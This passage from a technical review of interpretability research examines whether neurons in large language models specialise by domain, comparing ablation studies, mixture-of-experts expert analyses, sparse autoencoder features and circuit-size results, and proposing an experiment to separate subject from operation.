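Tasks in one domain tend to use similar words, which could make their neurons overlap even if no neuron specialised in a kind of reasoning. To test this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. Grouping by neurons had given an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. Grouping by prompts gave at most 0.39, using a sentence encoder, which turns each prompt into a vector representing its meaning. Averaged word vectors gave 0.36, a measure of shared vocabulary gave 0.12, and Qwen2.5-32B's own token embeddings gave 0.04.

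They then compared pairs of tasks while adjusting for how similar their prompts were. Pairs from the same domain still shared more neurons, but the size of the difference depended on how similarity was measured. It was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations after adjusting for the three simpler measures and only 0.14 after adjusting for the sentence encoder. Meaning and domain are therefore hard to separate in these tasks, although domain still accounts for some shared neurons that the encoder's measure doesn't.

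As another check, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small. It got both versions right in 77% of the language pairs but only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs, mostly because it preferred the same answer to both versions. Overlap was 2.67 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the six large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57. They conclude that the separation between domains depends on the model being able to do the tasks.

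This control shows that the prompts and the method don't produce four clear groups by themselves, but it is weak evidence about whether small models have specialised neurons. If a model can hardly distinguish two sums, its scores on them will be mostly noise, and noisy selections overlap less. GPT-2 Small also has just 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so each set contained about 37. The ratios are unstable too. Leaving out the social tasks raised GPT-2's ratio to 4.36, above Llama 3.1 70B's ratio of 3.5 with all the tasks included. By another measure, which divides the difference in overlap by its spread, GPT-2 remained below every large model.

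Neither check rules out an effect of the answers. The similarity measures compared only the prompts, and the scores come from the token just before the answer, where a neuron that promotes digits could help with many arithmetic tasks without calculating anything.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, separated calculation from vocabulary in five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their tasks included calculating "2 * 1 + 3", calculating "two times one plus three" and answering in words, and spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" without calculating it. For each task, they used integrated gradients to find its circuit, meaning the connections inside the model that matter most for the answer.

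The circuits for the two calculation tasks overlapped relatively strongly, although one task used numerals and the other used words. The circuits for calculating an expression and spelling out the same expression were not especially similar. This suggests that the operation matters more than the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the spelling-out circuit could also calculate reasonably well, perhaps because it included connections that spelling out didn't need.

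Kisako and colleagues also compared two kinds of parsing. In one task, the model had to find which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and in the other it had to find a key word in the structure of a short sentence. Neither task's circuit was much use for the other task. The connections ran between attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so the results are evidence that the model separates arithmetic from language, but not that it does so in individual neurons.

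### The "language network"

In an earlier study, *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) also borrowed from neuroscience but chose units by their activations. Neuroscientists locate the language network in a person's brain by finding the areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. The study gave language models 240 sentences and 240 such lists, each 12 items long, and chose the units with the highest t-values, which measure how reliably a unit was more active on the sentences.

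Removing the top 1% of these units severely damaged language in all ten models tested this way. For example, Llama 3.1 8B continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". With the same number of random units removed, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Removing even 0.125% of the units markedly lowered scores on three language benchmarks. The same approach found specialised units for reasoning in only three of the ten models and for social inference in only four.

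These units are coordinates of the residual stream, recorded at the end of each block. People often call them neurons, but they are not feed-forward neurons. Llama 3 8B has 32 blocks with 4,096 coordinates each, or 131,072 units in total. Many neurons contribute to each coordinate, so setting a coordinate to zero erases much more than one neuron's output. The study therefore can't show whether feed-forward neurons specialise in language. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) used a similar t-test on feed-forward neurons, comparing acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones.

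Hanna and colleagues suspect that the damage came from removing a few outlier units, whose activations can be 20 times larger than those of other units in their layer. Removing such units can severely impair a model, and they argue that a method based on differences in activation tends to select them. But AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by t-value, which divides the difference by a measure of its variability. Multiplying a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-value unchanged, so large activations alone don't raise a unit's rank. Some outliers may still be among the selected units, and repeating the ablation with them left intact would show how much of the damage they account for.

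In their own experiments, Hanna and colleagues compared formal language tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, with functional ones that use language to do something else, such as tracking which box contains an apple. For each task, they looked for a small circuit in each of five models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, that could recover at least 85% of the model's performance. They tested whether the circuit was *sufficient* by keeping its connections and replacing everything else with values from the alternative input, which is the reverse of an ablation.

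There was little sign of a single language network in the circuits. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks and 0.11 between the two groups. Running each task with another task's circuit separated the groups more clearly. On a scale where 1 is the intact model's performance and 0 is its performance on the alternative input, the median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones. Across the groups, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. So circuits helped more with other tasks of their own kind, but even there they helped only a little.

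When Hanna and colleagues repeated this with single coordinates instead of connections, the formal tasks formed a clearer group. They call these coordinates neurons, but the coordinates belong to the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward layers, not to the hidden layer. Every circuit included every feed-forward layer, so no whole layer was reserved for one group of tasks, and any specialisation in the feed-forward part of these models must be inside the layers.

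The language tasks in Han and colleagues' experiment had much more in common with each other than with other tasks (9.9% against 1.0%). Some of this may come from near-duplicate tasks, since three of the eight test agreement between a determiner and a noun, as in "that boy" and "those boys". Hanna and colleagues' five formal tasks were more varied.

### Why the two August studies disagree

The experiments of Han and colleagues and of Armstrong and colleagues differ in almost every respect:

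| | Han and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues, academic subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | kinds of task | subjects of multiple-choice questions |
| Choice of neurons | estimated effect on the answer | share of average activation |
| Where they scored neurons | last token before the answer | all tokens of the question |
| Models | 24 to 123 billion parameters | 1.5 to 7 billion parameters |
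| Neurons removed | usually 0.1% | 2% |
| Replacement | usually the alternative-input value | zero |
| Damage to own domain, relative to others | about 10 times | at most 2.4 times |

The *fraction removed* could explain much of the gap by itself. Han and colleagues repeated their ablations in Qwen2.5-32B with larger sets:

| Neurons removed | Drop within domains | Drop across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
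| 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points | 2.6 |

(The figures in this table appear to give each domain equal weight, which would explain why the drop for 0.1% is about 19 points rather than 25.9.) At 2%, the ratio would probably be between 2.6 and 4.7, not far above Armstrong and colleagues' highest ratio of 2.4. The two studies' measurements may therefore differ less than their conclusions. Both found more damage within a domain than outside it, and how much more depends strongly on the size of the set.

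The *replacement value* is a less likely explanation. Zeroing the neurons did much less damage than giving them values from alternative inputs, but the damage was still selective. In Qwen2.5-32B, the ratios with zero ablation were 12 for language, 9 for formal reasoning, 6 for physical reasoning and 2.5 for social reasoning. Only the ratio for social reasoning is close to the result for academic subjects.

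*Model size* is hard to rule out, because the two studies have no size in common. The ablation ratio did not rise or fall steadily with size in Han and colleagues' models. It was 6.1 at 24 billion parameters, about 12 in the two 32-billion models and 8.5 at 123 billion. Li and Subramani found partly separate neurons for different tasks in models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters when they ranked neurons by estimated effect. Small models can therefore have such neurons, though perhaps fewer or weaker ones.

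The choice of neurons is a stronger candidate. Armstrong and colleagues' sets would never include a neuron like D, which helps to decide between two answers but has an ordinary average activation. Their method would favour neurons that respond to a subject's vocabulary, which may not be necessary for choosing the right option. The model's choice of answer to a biology question might depend on a specialised set of neurons, but averaging activations over all the question's tokens could easily hide this.

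The difference between tasks and subjects could also reconcile the results. Making a verb agree with its subject and adding two numbers are different operations, but answering a question about either biology or law may involve recalling a fact and comparing it with the options. A model could therefore have separate neurons for grammar and calculation but use mostly the same ones for biology and law questions. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that removing code neurons damages arithmetic would fit this, since Han and colleagues also found that code and arithmetic tasks share neurons.

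The division isn't clean, though, because Armstrong and colleagues' quantitative group includes algebra, physics and formal logic, so it differs from the humanities in its operations as well as its subject. Some evidence also suggests that topics can be separable. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) asked a model to name both the topic of a text and an abstract pattern in it, such as a tipping point. When the neurons for the pattern were silenced, about 4% of the model's 1.1 million, the model could still name the topic but not the pattern. Silencing the topic's neurons had the opposite effect. Yet very few of the neurons served only one pattern or topic, so a search for exclusive neurons would have missed most of them. Naming a topic is also much easier than answering exam questions about it, and the model might lose one ability without losing the other.

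Armstrong and colleagues cite a further paper, by Song, He and colleagues (2024), for "culture-specific" neurons, but its title asks a question closer to this one: *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*

### An experiment that would decide

An easy first step would be to rank neurons by activation share on Han and colleagues' 46 tasks. Qwen2.5 is a convenient model family for this because Armstrong and colleagues tested its 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Han and colleagues tested its 32- and 72-billion-parameter models. If neurons chosen by activation also separated the four domains, the selection method could not be the main reason for the disagreement.

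A fuller experiment would vary the subject and the operation independently. All the answers should be numbers, so that the form of the answer can't give the operation away:

| | Biology | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | chambers in a human heart (4) or a frog's heart (3) | judges on the US Supreme Court (9) or amendments in the Bill of Rights (10) |
| Calculation | cells after one cell has divided 3 times (8) or 4 times (16) | total fine at $2 a day for 4 days (8) or 5 days (10) |

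Each cell of the table would need hundreds of such pairs. For each one, researchers would choose equal numbers of neurons by activation share and by attribution, then replace their activations with averages. They would repeat this with 0.1% and 2% of the neurons in several sizes of Qwen2.5.

Removing the neurons for recalling biology should impair recalling law more than calculating in biology if neurons specialise by operation, and the reverse if they specialise by subject. If this result changes with the method used to select neurons, the two August studies disagree because they selected different neurons. If it changes only with the number of neurons removed, the studies probably captured the same organisation at different scales.

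## Neurons compared with clusters, experts and learned features

All the rankings described so far score neurons one at a time, even when researchers then delete thousands of them together. Such rankings can miss a domain that the model represents with a combination of neurons, each also active on other text. Gurnee and colleagues found, for example, that three neurons together picked out the phrase "social security", which none identified alone. Researchers have therefore also looked for domains in clusters of neurons, in the separate blocks of mixture-of-experts models, and in directions that combine many neurons.

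### Clusters of neurons

One way to cluster neurons uses only their weights. In a plain feed-forward layer, neuron i's activation depends on k_i · x, so two neurons with nearly identical input weights are active on nearly the same tokens. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) split the feed-forward layers of trained models into groups of neurons, so that the model could run only some groups on each token. Neurons with similar input weights can still have different effects, because their output vectors can point in opposite directions.

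In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for functional groups. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) cite that study in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* as evidence that specific neurons are responsible for distinct functions. But they object that the sets of neurons found in earlier work overlap considerably, and try to find modules that don't.

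Their method sorts neurons and text samples into modules at the same time, without any labels. For each neuron and sample, it takes the average absolute activation over the sample's tokens, standardised so that every neuron is on the same scale. It then looks for K modules, each with its own neurons and its own samples, that maximise

L = (mean activation within modules) × (balance)

where the balance is the harmonic mean of the modules' sizes, and a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of samples. The algorithm moves each neuron in turn to the module that raises L most, does the same for the samples, and repeats until nothing moves.

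In Qwen2.5-7B with ten modules, the mean activation within modules was 0.70, so a typical neuron was about 0.7 standard deviations more active on its own module's samples than on all samples. The best of the standard clustering methods reached 0.64, so most of the new method's advantage in L came from more balanced modules. Neurons were far from exclusively active on their own module's samples. If a neuron's values are normally distributed, roughly a quarter of the samples in its own module activate it less than its overall average.

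The modules don't overlap because Yu and colleagues required every neuron to belong to exactly one, so the lack of overlap is not a finding about the model. A neuron with a standardised activation of 1.0 on code and 0.9 on mathematics would go into the code module, and the result would not show its role in mathematics. They present the one-module rule as a simplification that identifies each neuron's primary function, which is reasonable.

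The balance term also penalises small modules. Suppose there are 1,000 neurons and two modules with 500 samples each. An even split gives a balance of 250,000, while a split into 10 and 990 neurons gives 9,900. The uneven split would need a mean activation about 25 times higher to be chosen. If only 1% of a model's neurons specialised in code, this method would probably put them in a much larger module.

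In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) found a much looser organisation. They pruned Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna to estimate how much each model's components contributed to performance on different datasets. They then linked the components to the cognitive skills each dataset requires, and grouped skills that depended on similar components.

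Each community of components had a distinctive mix of skills, but the communities did not match standard categories such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition. Bhandari and colleagues therefore conclude that skills are spread across interacting communities instead of each occupying its own region.

They also fine-tuned the models on datasets for particular skills. Training only the matching community changed the weights most, but gave no clear gain in accuracy over training a random set of components of the same size. Training all the components gave the highest accuracy. This is weak evidence against specialisation, because it tests which parts of a model can learn a skill, not which parts it already uses. Deleting parts of the network removed the ability to label names from Lo and colleagues' models, but the pruned models regained it using other parts.

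### When the architecture supplies the groups

A mixture-of-experts model groups neurons by design, replacing a feed-forward layer with many smaller ones called experts. For each token, a router chooses a few experts, and the layer takes a weighted sum of their outputs. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts of 768 neurons in each layer and uses eight of them per token. If experts specialised by domain, one might handle code and another medicine.

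*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, compares experts with neurons in six such models. Its score for a neuron on a domain is

importance = √( Σ_t (p_t · a_t)² ) · ‖v‖

where a_t is the key activation on token t, p_t is the router's weight for the neuron's expert (zero if the router didn't choose it), and ‖v‖ is the length of the neuron's output vector. Unlike most of the scores described earlier, this one measures the size of what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

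Ranking by share makes low overlap between domains almost inevitable, but the score does not, because it doesn't compare domains with each other. For the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, as described earlier, overlap was 58–74% within a domain and 15–24% across domains. The contrast also appeared with the top 1%, where overlap was 51–68% within a domain and 8–13% across domains.

Each domain's neurons were concentrated in a minority of experts. At a selection rate of 6.25%, about a tenth of the experts held between 42% and 74% of a domain's selected neurons, depending on the model. Zhou and colleagues also identified experts that held an unusually large share of the selected neurons for only one domain, so the concentration was not simply due to the same experts being busy in every domain. In Qwen3, these domain-specific experts made up 16% of all experts. The router sent them 40% of their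 own domain's traffic, on text not used to identify them, and 14% of the traffic from other domains.

So experts do specialise by domain, but only partly. Even in Qwen3, 60% of a domain's traffic went to experts outside its preferred set. In the older Qwen1.5, the preferred experts received 27% of their own domain's traffic and 23% of other domains' traffic, which is very little specialisation.

Different domains also use different neurons within the same expert, so an expert is too coarse a unit for describing domain specialisation. In Qwen3, the sets of neurons selected from two samples of the same domain overlapped by 66%. The overlap would have been 38% if the samples had matched only in how many neurons were selected from each expert, with the neurons within each expert chosen at random. Sets from different domains overlapped by 16%, compared with the 29% expected if the neurons within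 each expert were ranked in the same order for all text.

Differences in vocabulary don't explain most of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap. When Zhou and colleagues recalculated the scores using only tokens that occurred in every sample of every domain (between 6 and 11 distinct tokens), the gap kept 74–91% of its size. The same token must therefore activate different neurons in different domains. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of Armstrong and colleagues' hypothesis, in which domains activate different neurons only because they use different tokens. But the words surrounding the shared tokens still differed, so the neurons may respond to nearby vocabulary rather than to the subject.

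The separation appeared early in training. After 20 billion tokens, the OLMoE model's overlap was already 71% within a domain and 21% across domains, close to the final 74% and 24%. But which neurons were most important kept changing, and their importance rankings at the first and last checkpoints of pre-training had a correlation of only 0.34. A list of code neurons from one checkpoint could therefore be badly out of date at a later one, even though the model is just as specialised.

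The earliest checkpoint had already seen 20 billion tokens, so this doesn't show how much of the separation came from training. A checkpoint with random weights would be a useful baseline, as it was for Mistral.

### Deleting a tenth of the neurons

Zhou and colleagues also zeroed the top 10% of neurons for each domain and tested the model on tasks from that domain. Some of the results, in per cent correct, were:

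| Test | Neurons removed | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 76.4 | 97.1 | 92.2 | 68.2 |
| GSM8K | Random | 75.7 | 96.6 | 88.5 | 54.4 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics, free-form | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics, multiple-choice | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| C-Eval | None | 83.4 | 84.4 | 69.2 | 37.4 |
| C-Eval | Random | 80.9 | 82.8 | 64.5 | 34.6 |
| C-Eval | Chinese, free-form | 29.7 | 76.8 | 46.3 | 24.1 |
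| C-Eval | Chinese, multiple-choice | 26.8 | 37.4 | 27.4 | 24.2 |

Removing the code neurons was as destructive as removing the mathematics neurons, lowering accuracy on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in all six models. Removing random neurons never lowered accuracy by more than 16 points on any test.

These results show that the selected neurons were necessary for their domain, but not that they were specific to it. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of deleting each set only on its own domain. Deleting the code neurons might also have made the model much worse at mathematics or English.

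Most of the neurons in each deleted 10% were probably important for other kinds of text as well. At a selection rate of 6.25%, only 28–40% of the neurons in a typical set belonged to no other set, and at 12.5% only 19–25% did. The nine sets include two formats for most domains, so some of the sharing is within a domain, such as between medical questions and medical prose.

A score of zero on a programming or mathematics test can also result from general damage, because these tests require a long answer in which one mistake often makes the whole answer wrong. When the experimenters removed a random 25% of Qwen3's neurons, its scores on both programming tests and a harder mathematics test fell to at most 0.6%. Removing a random 10% is also a weak control, because those neurons aren't matched for the size of their contributions.

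This experiment would test separability if it also ran every test after every deletion and compared two kinds of deletion. The first would remove only neurons that belong to a single domain's set. The second would remove an equal number of neurons that contribute as much on that domain but also belong to other domains' sets.

Ablation scores can mislead readers who don't also check the model's answers. In Qwen1.5, removing the neurons for multiple-choice medicine raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical research questions, from 14.6% to 46.4%. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. The ablated model mostly answered "yes" or "no", which are more often correct, but it still scored below the 55.2% it would have got by always answering "yes".

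### One domain, two formats

Zhou and colleagues compared neurons selected using multiple-choice questions with neurons selected using free-form text, for chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese. Overlap between formats averaged 35%, compared with 61–67% between two samples in the same format.

Subject matter still affected the overlap. At a selection rate of 6.25%, the two medical sets overlapped more than any other pair in five of the six models, at 41–52%. In the sixth, OLMoE, the two Chinese sets overlapped most, at 61%. Domains also remained clearly separate when the experimenters compared only texts in the same format.

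The 35% isn't purely an effect of format, because the two formats came from different datasets. The multiple-choice mathematics set included general science questions, and the free-form medical text included conversations with doctors. But this makes the result more relevant to studies that use a single dataset for each domain. If a study identifies "medical neurons" using only exam questions, many of them may respond to exam questions in general, or to something else the dataset's texts share, and a search using medical conversations might not find them.

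The C-Eval results show how this could change a conclusion. In Qwen3.5, deleting the Chinese neurons chosen from free-form text lowered accuracy by only 8 points, while deleting those chosen from multiple-choice questions lowered it by 47. A researcher who tried only the first set might have concluded that the model can answer questions in Chinese almost as well without its Chinese neurons. The second set matched the test in more than format, since the experimenters chose it using other questions from C-Eval and a similar Chinese exam.

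The choice of calibration text also affects how well a pruned model keeps its abilities. Zhou and colleagues removed the half of Qwen3's neurons that seemed least important over eleven sets of text, and the pruned model scored 0.6% on the programming test HumanEval. When they selected neurons using only the five free-form sets, the pruned model scored 63.4%.

A safer procedure would be to select neurons using at least two datasets in different formats, keep those that appear in every selection, and test them on another dataset. The academic-subject experiment by Armstrong and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, so the biomedical neurons it identified may not be the ones the models would use to write an essay about biology.

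### Directions that combine many neurons

Superposition gives a different reason to doubt the single neuron as a unit. If a network stores features as directions that cut across neurons, the natural approach is to look for those directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a model's internal vectors. It computes

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

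where x is the model's vector and f has many more entries than x. Training pushes x̂ to be as close as possible to x while keeping most of f at zero. Each vector then becomes a sum of a few columns of W_dec, and these columns are the learned features.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoders to look for language-specific features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same sentences through the models in ten languages to keep the subject matter constant. They scored each feature for a given language by subtracting its mean activation in the other languages from its mean in that language. In most languages, one feature scored far above the rest.

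These features respond to context as well as to individual words. When a French or Korean noun was put at the end of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature became more active on that noun and the feature for the noun's own language became less active. The test used only five simple sentences per language, but it directly separates the effect of context from the effect of the token.

Deng and colleagues then removed each language's top two features from the residual stream by directional ablation:

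x′ = x − (d · x) d

where d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The loss rose much more in the target language than in others. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing two French features together did much more harm to French than the separate effects would suggest. The separation wasn't perfect, because in six layers the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, and removing it harmed Spanish too.

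This is good evidence that the residual stream represents languages in a fairly separable way, but it doesn't show which neurons are responsible. Many neurons and attention heads, across all the layers up to that point, can contribute to one direction. The formula removes everything along d, whatever its source, so it also removes part of any other feature whose direction isn't perpendicular to d. A model could have a cleanly removable French direction even if every neuron that contributes to it also serves other languages.

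Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, kept the connection to neurons by decomposing the key activations themselves. They record a layer's activations in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as

A ≈ Z · Y

Each column of Z defines a feature as a combination of neurons, and Y gives the strength of each feature on each token. The entries of Y can't be negative, but Z can have negative entries, so a feature can include neurons with negative activations. The method keeps the features sparse by setting all but the largest entries in each column of Z to zero.

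Here is an invented example with three neurons:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python feature | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| JavaScript feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A Python token with activations of 2, 2 and 0 has the Python feature at strength 2. Neuron 1 is equally active on both programming languages, so a ranking that compared the two languages would discard it, although both features depend on it. Deleting neuron 1 would harm performance on both languages, while deleting neuron 2 would harm performance only on Python.

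Shafran and colleagues found this kind of arrangement in real models. Features for the days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. When they applied the method again to the features, it merged those for JavaScript and Python into a broader programming feature. This fits the pruning results, in which Python was much harder to separate from other code than code was from general text. If domains are organised like this, there may be no single answer to whether a neuron is "for Python" or "for code".

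To check whether the features were meaningful, Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each one from the text that activated it most, then generated new sentences that did or did not express that description. Over 75% of the features matched the model's activations more closely on sentences that expressed the concept than on those that did not, although even a tiny difference counted. Existing sparse autoencoders trained on the layers' outputs had comparable results. Amplifying the features also steered the models' writing towards the concept more effectively than the autoencoders' features did. These tests show that the features are selective and can influence the output, but not that a domain depends on them.

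### How many neurons does one task need?

Despite superposition, neurons can work as well as learned features for tracing how a model performs a narrow task. Arora and colleagues compared the two on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using an existing benchmark with four sentence templates. For example, the model must prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, the researchers used 300 sentence pairs to find the most important neurons or features and another 40 pairs to test them.

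They wanted the smallest circuit that passed two tests. Let m be the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms, and let "ablated" mean replaced with an average value. Then

faithfulness = [m(all but the circuit ablated) − m(everything ablated)] / [m(intact) − m(everything ablated)]

completeness = [m(circuit ablated) − m(everything ablated)] / [m(intact) − m(everything ablated)]

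A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can do the task by itself, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model cannot do it without the circuit.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are, partly because they used the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output. Switching to key activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than sparse autoencoder features did. The remaining gap closed when Arora and colleagues used another attribution method, RelP, which calculates gradients as if each nonlinearity multiplied its input by a fixed number. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both tests.

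This removes one argument against studying neurons, that circuits made of them are always too large to be useful. It also shows how much circuit size depends on the attribution method, since the neurons were the same in both comparisons. But a small circuit doesn't show that each of its neurons has a single meaning. If one of the 200 also responds to drug names, tests using four grammar templates would not reveal it.

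Even if a task's circuit is small, its neurons may also serve other domains. Suppose that agreement depends on 200 neurons, closing brackets in code also depends on 200, and the two sets share 150. Both circuits are sparse, but ablating either would probably ruin both abilities. To detect this overlap, researchers have to ablate the circuit for one task and test the model on the others, as Li and Subramani did.

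A domain also contains many tasks. If code involved 1,000 small tasks with 200 neurons each and no overlap, it would need 200,000 neurons, or 44% of the 458,752 in Llama 3.1 8B. If the tasks shared most of their neurons, a few thousand might be enough. Each task's circuit would be equally sparse in both cases, but deleting a small set of neurons could remove most of the model's coding ability only in the second case.
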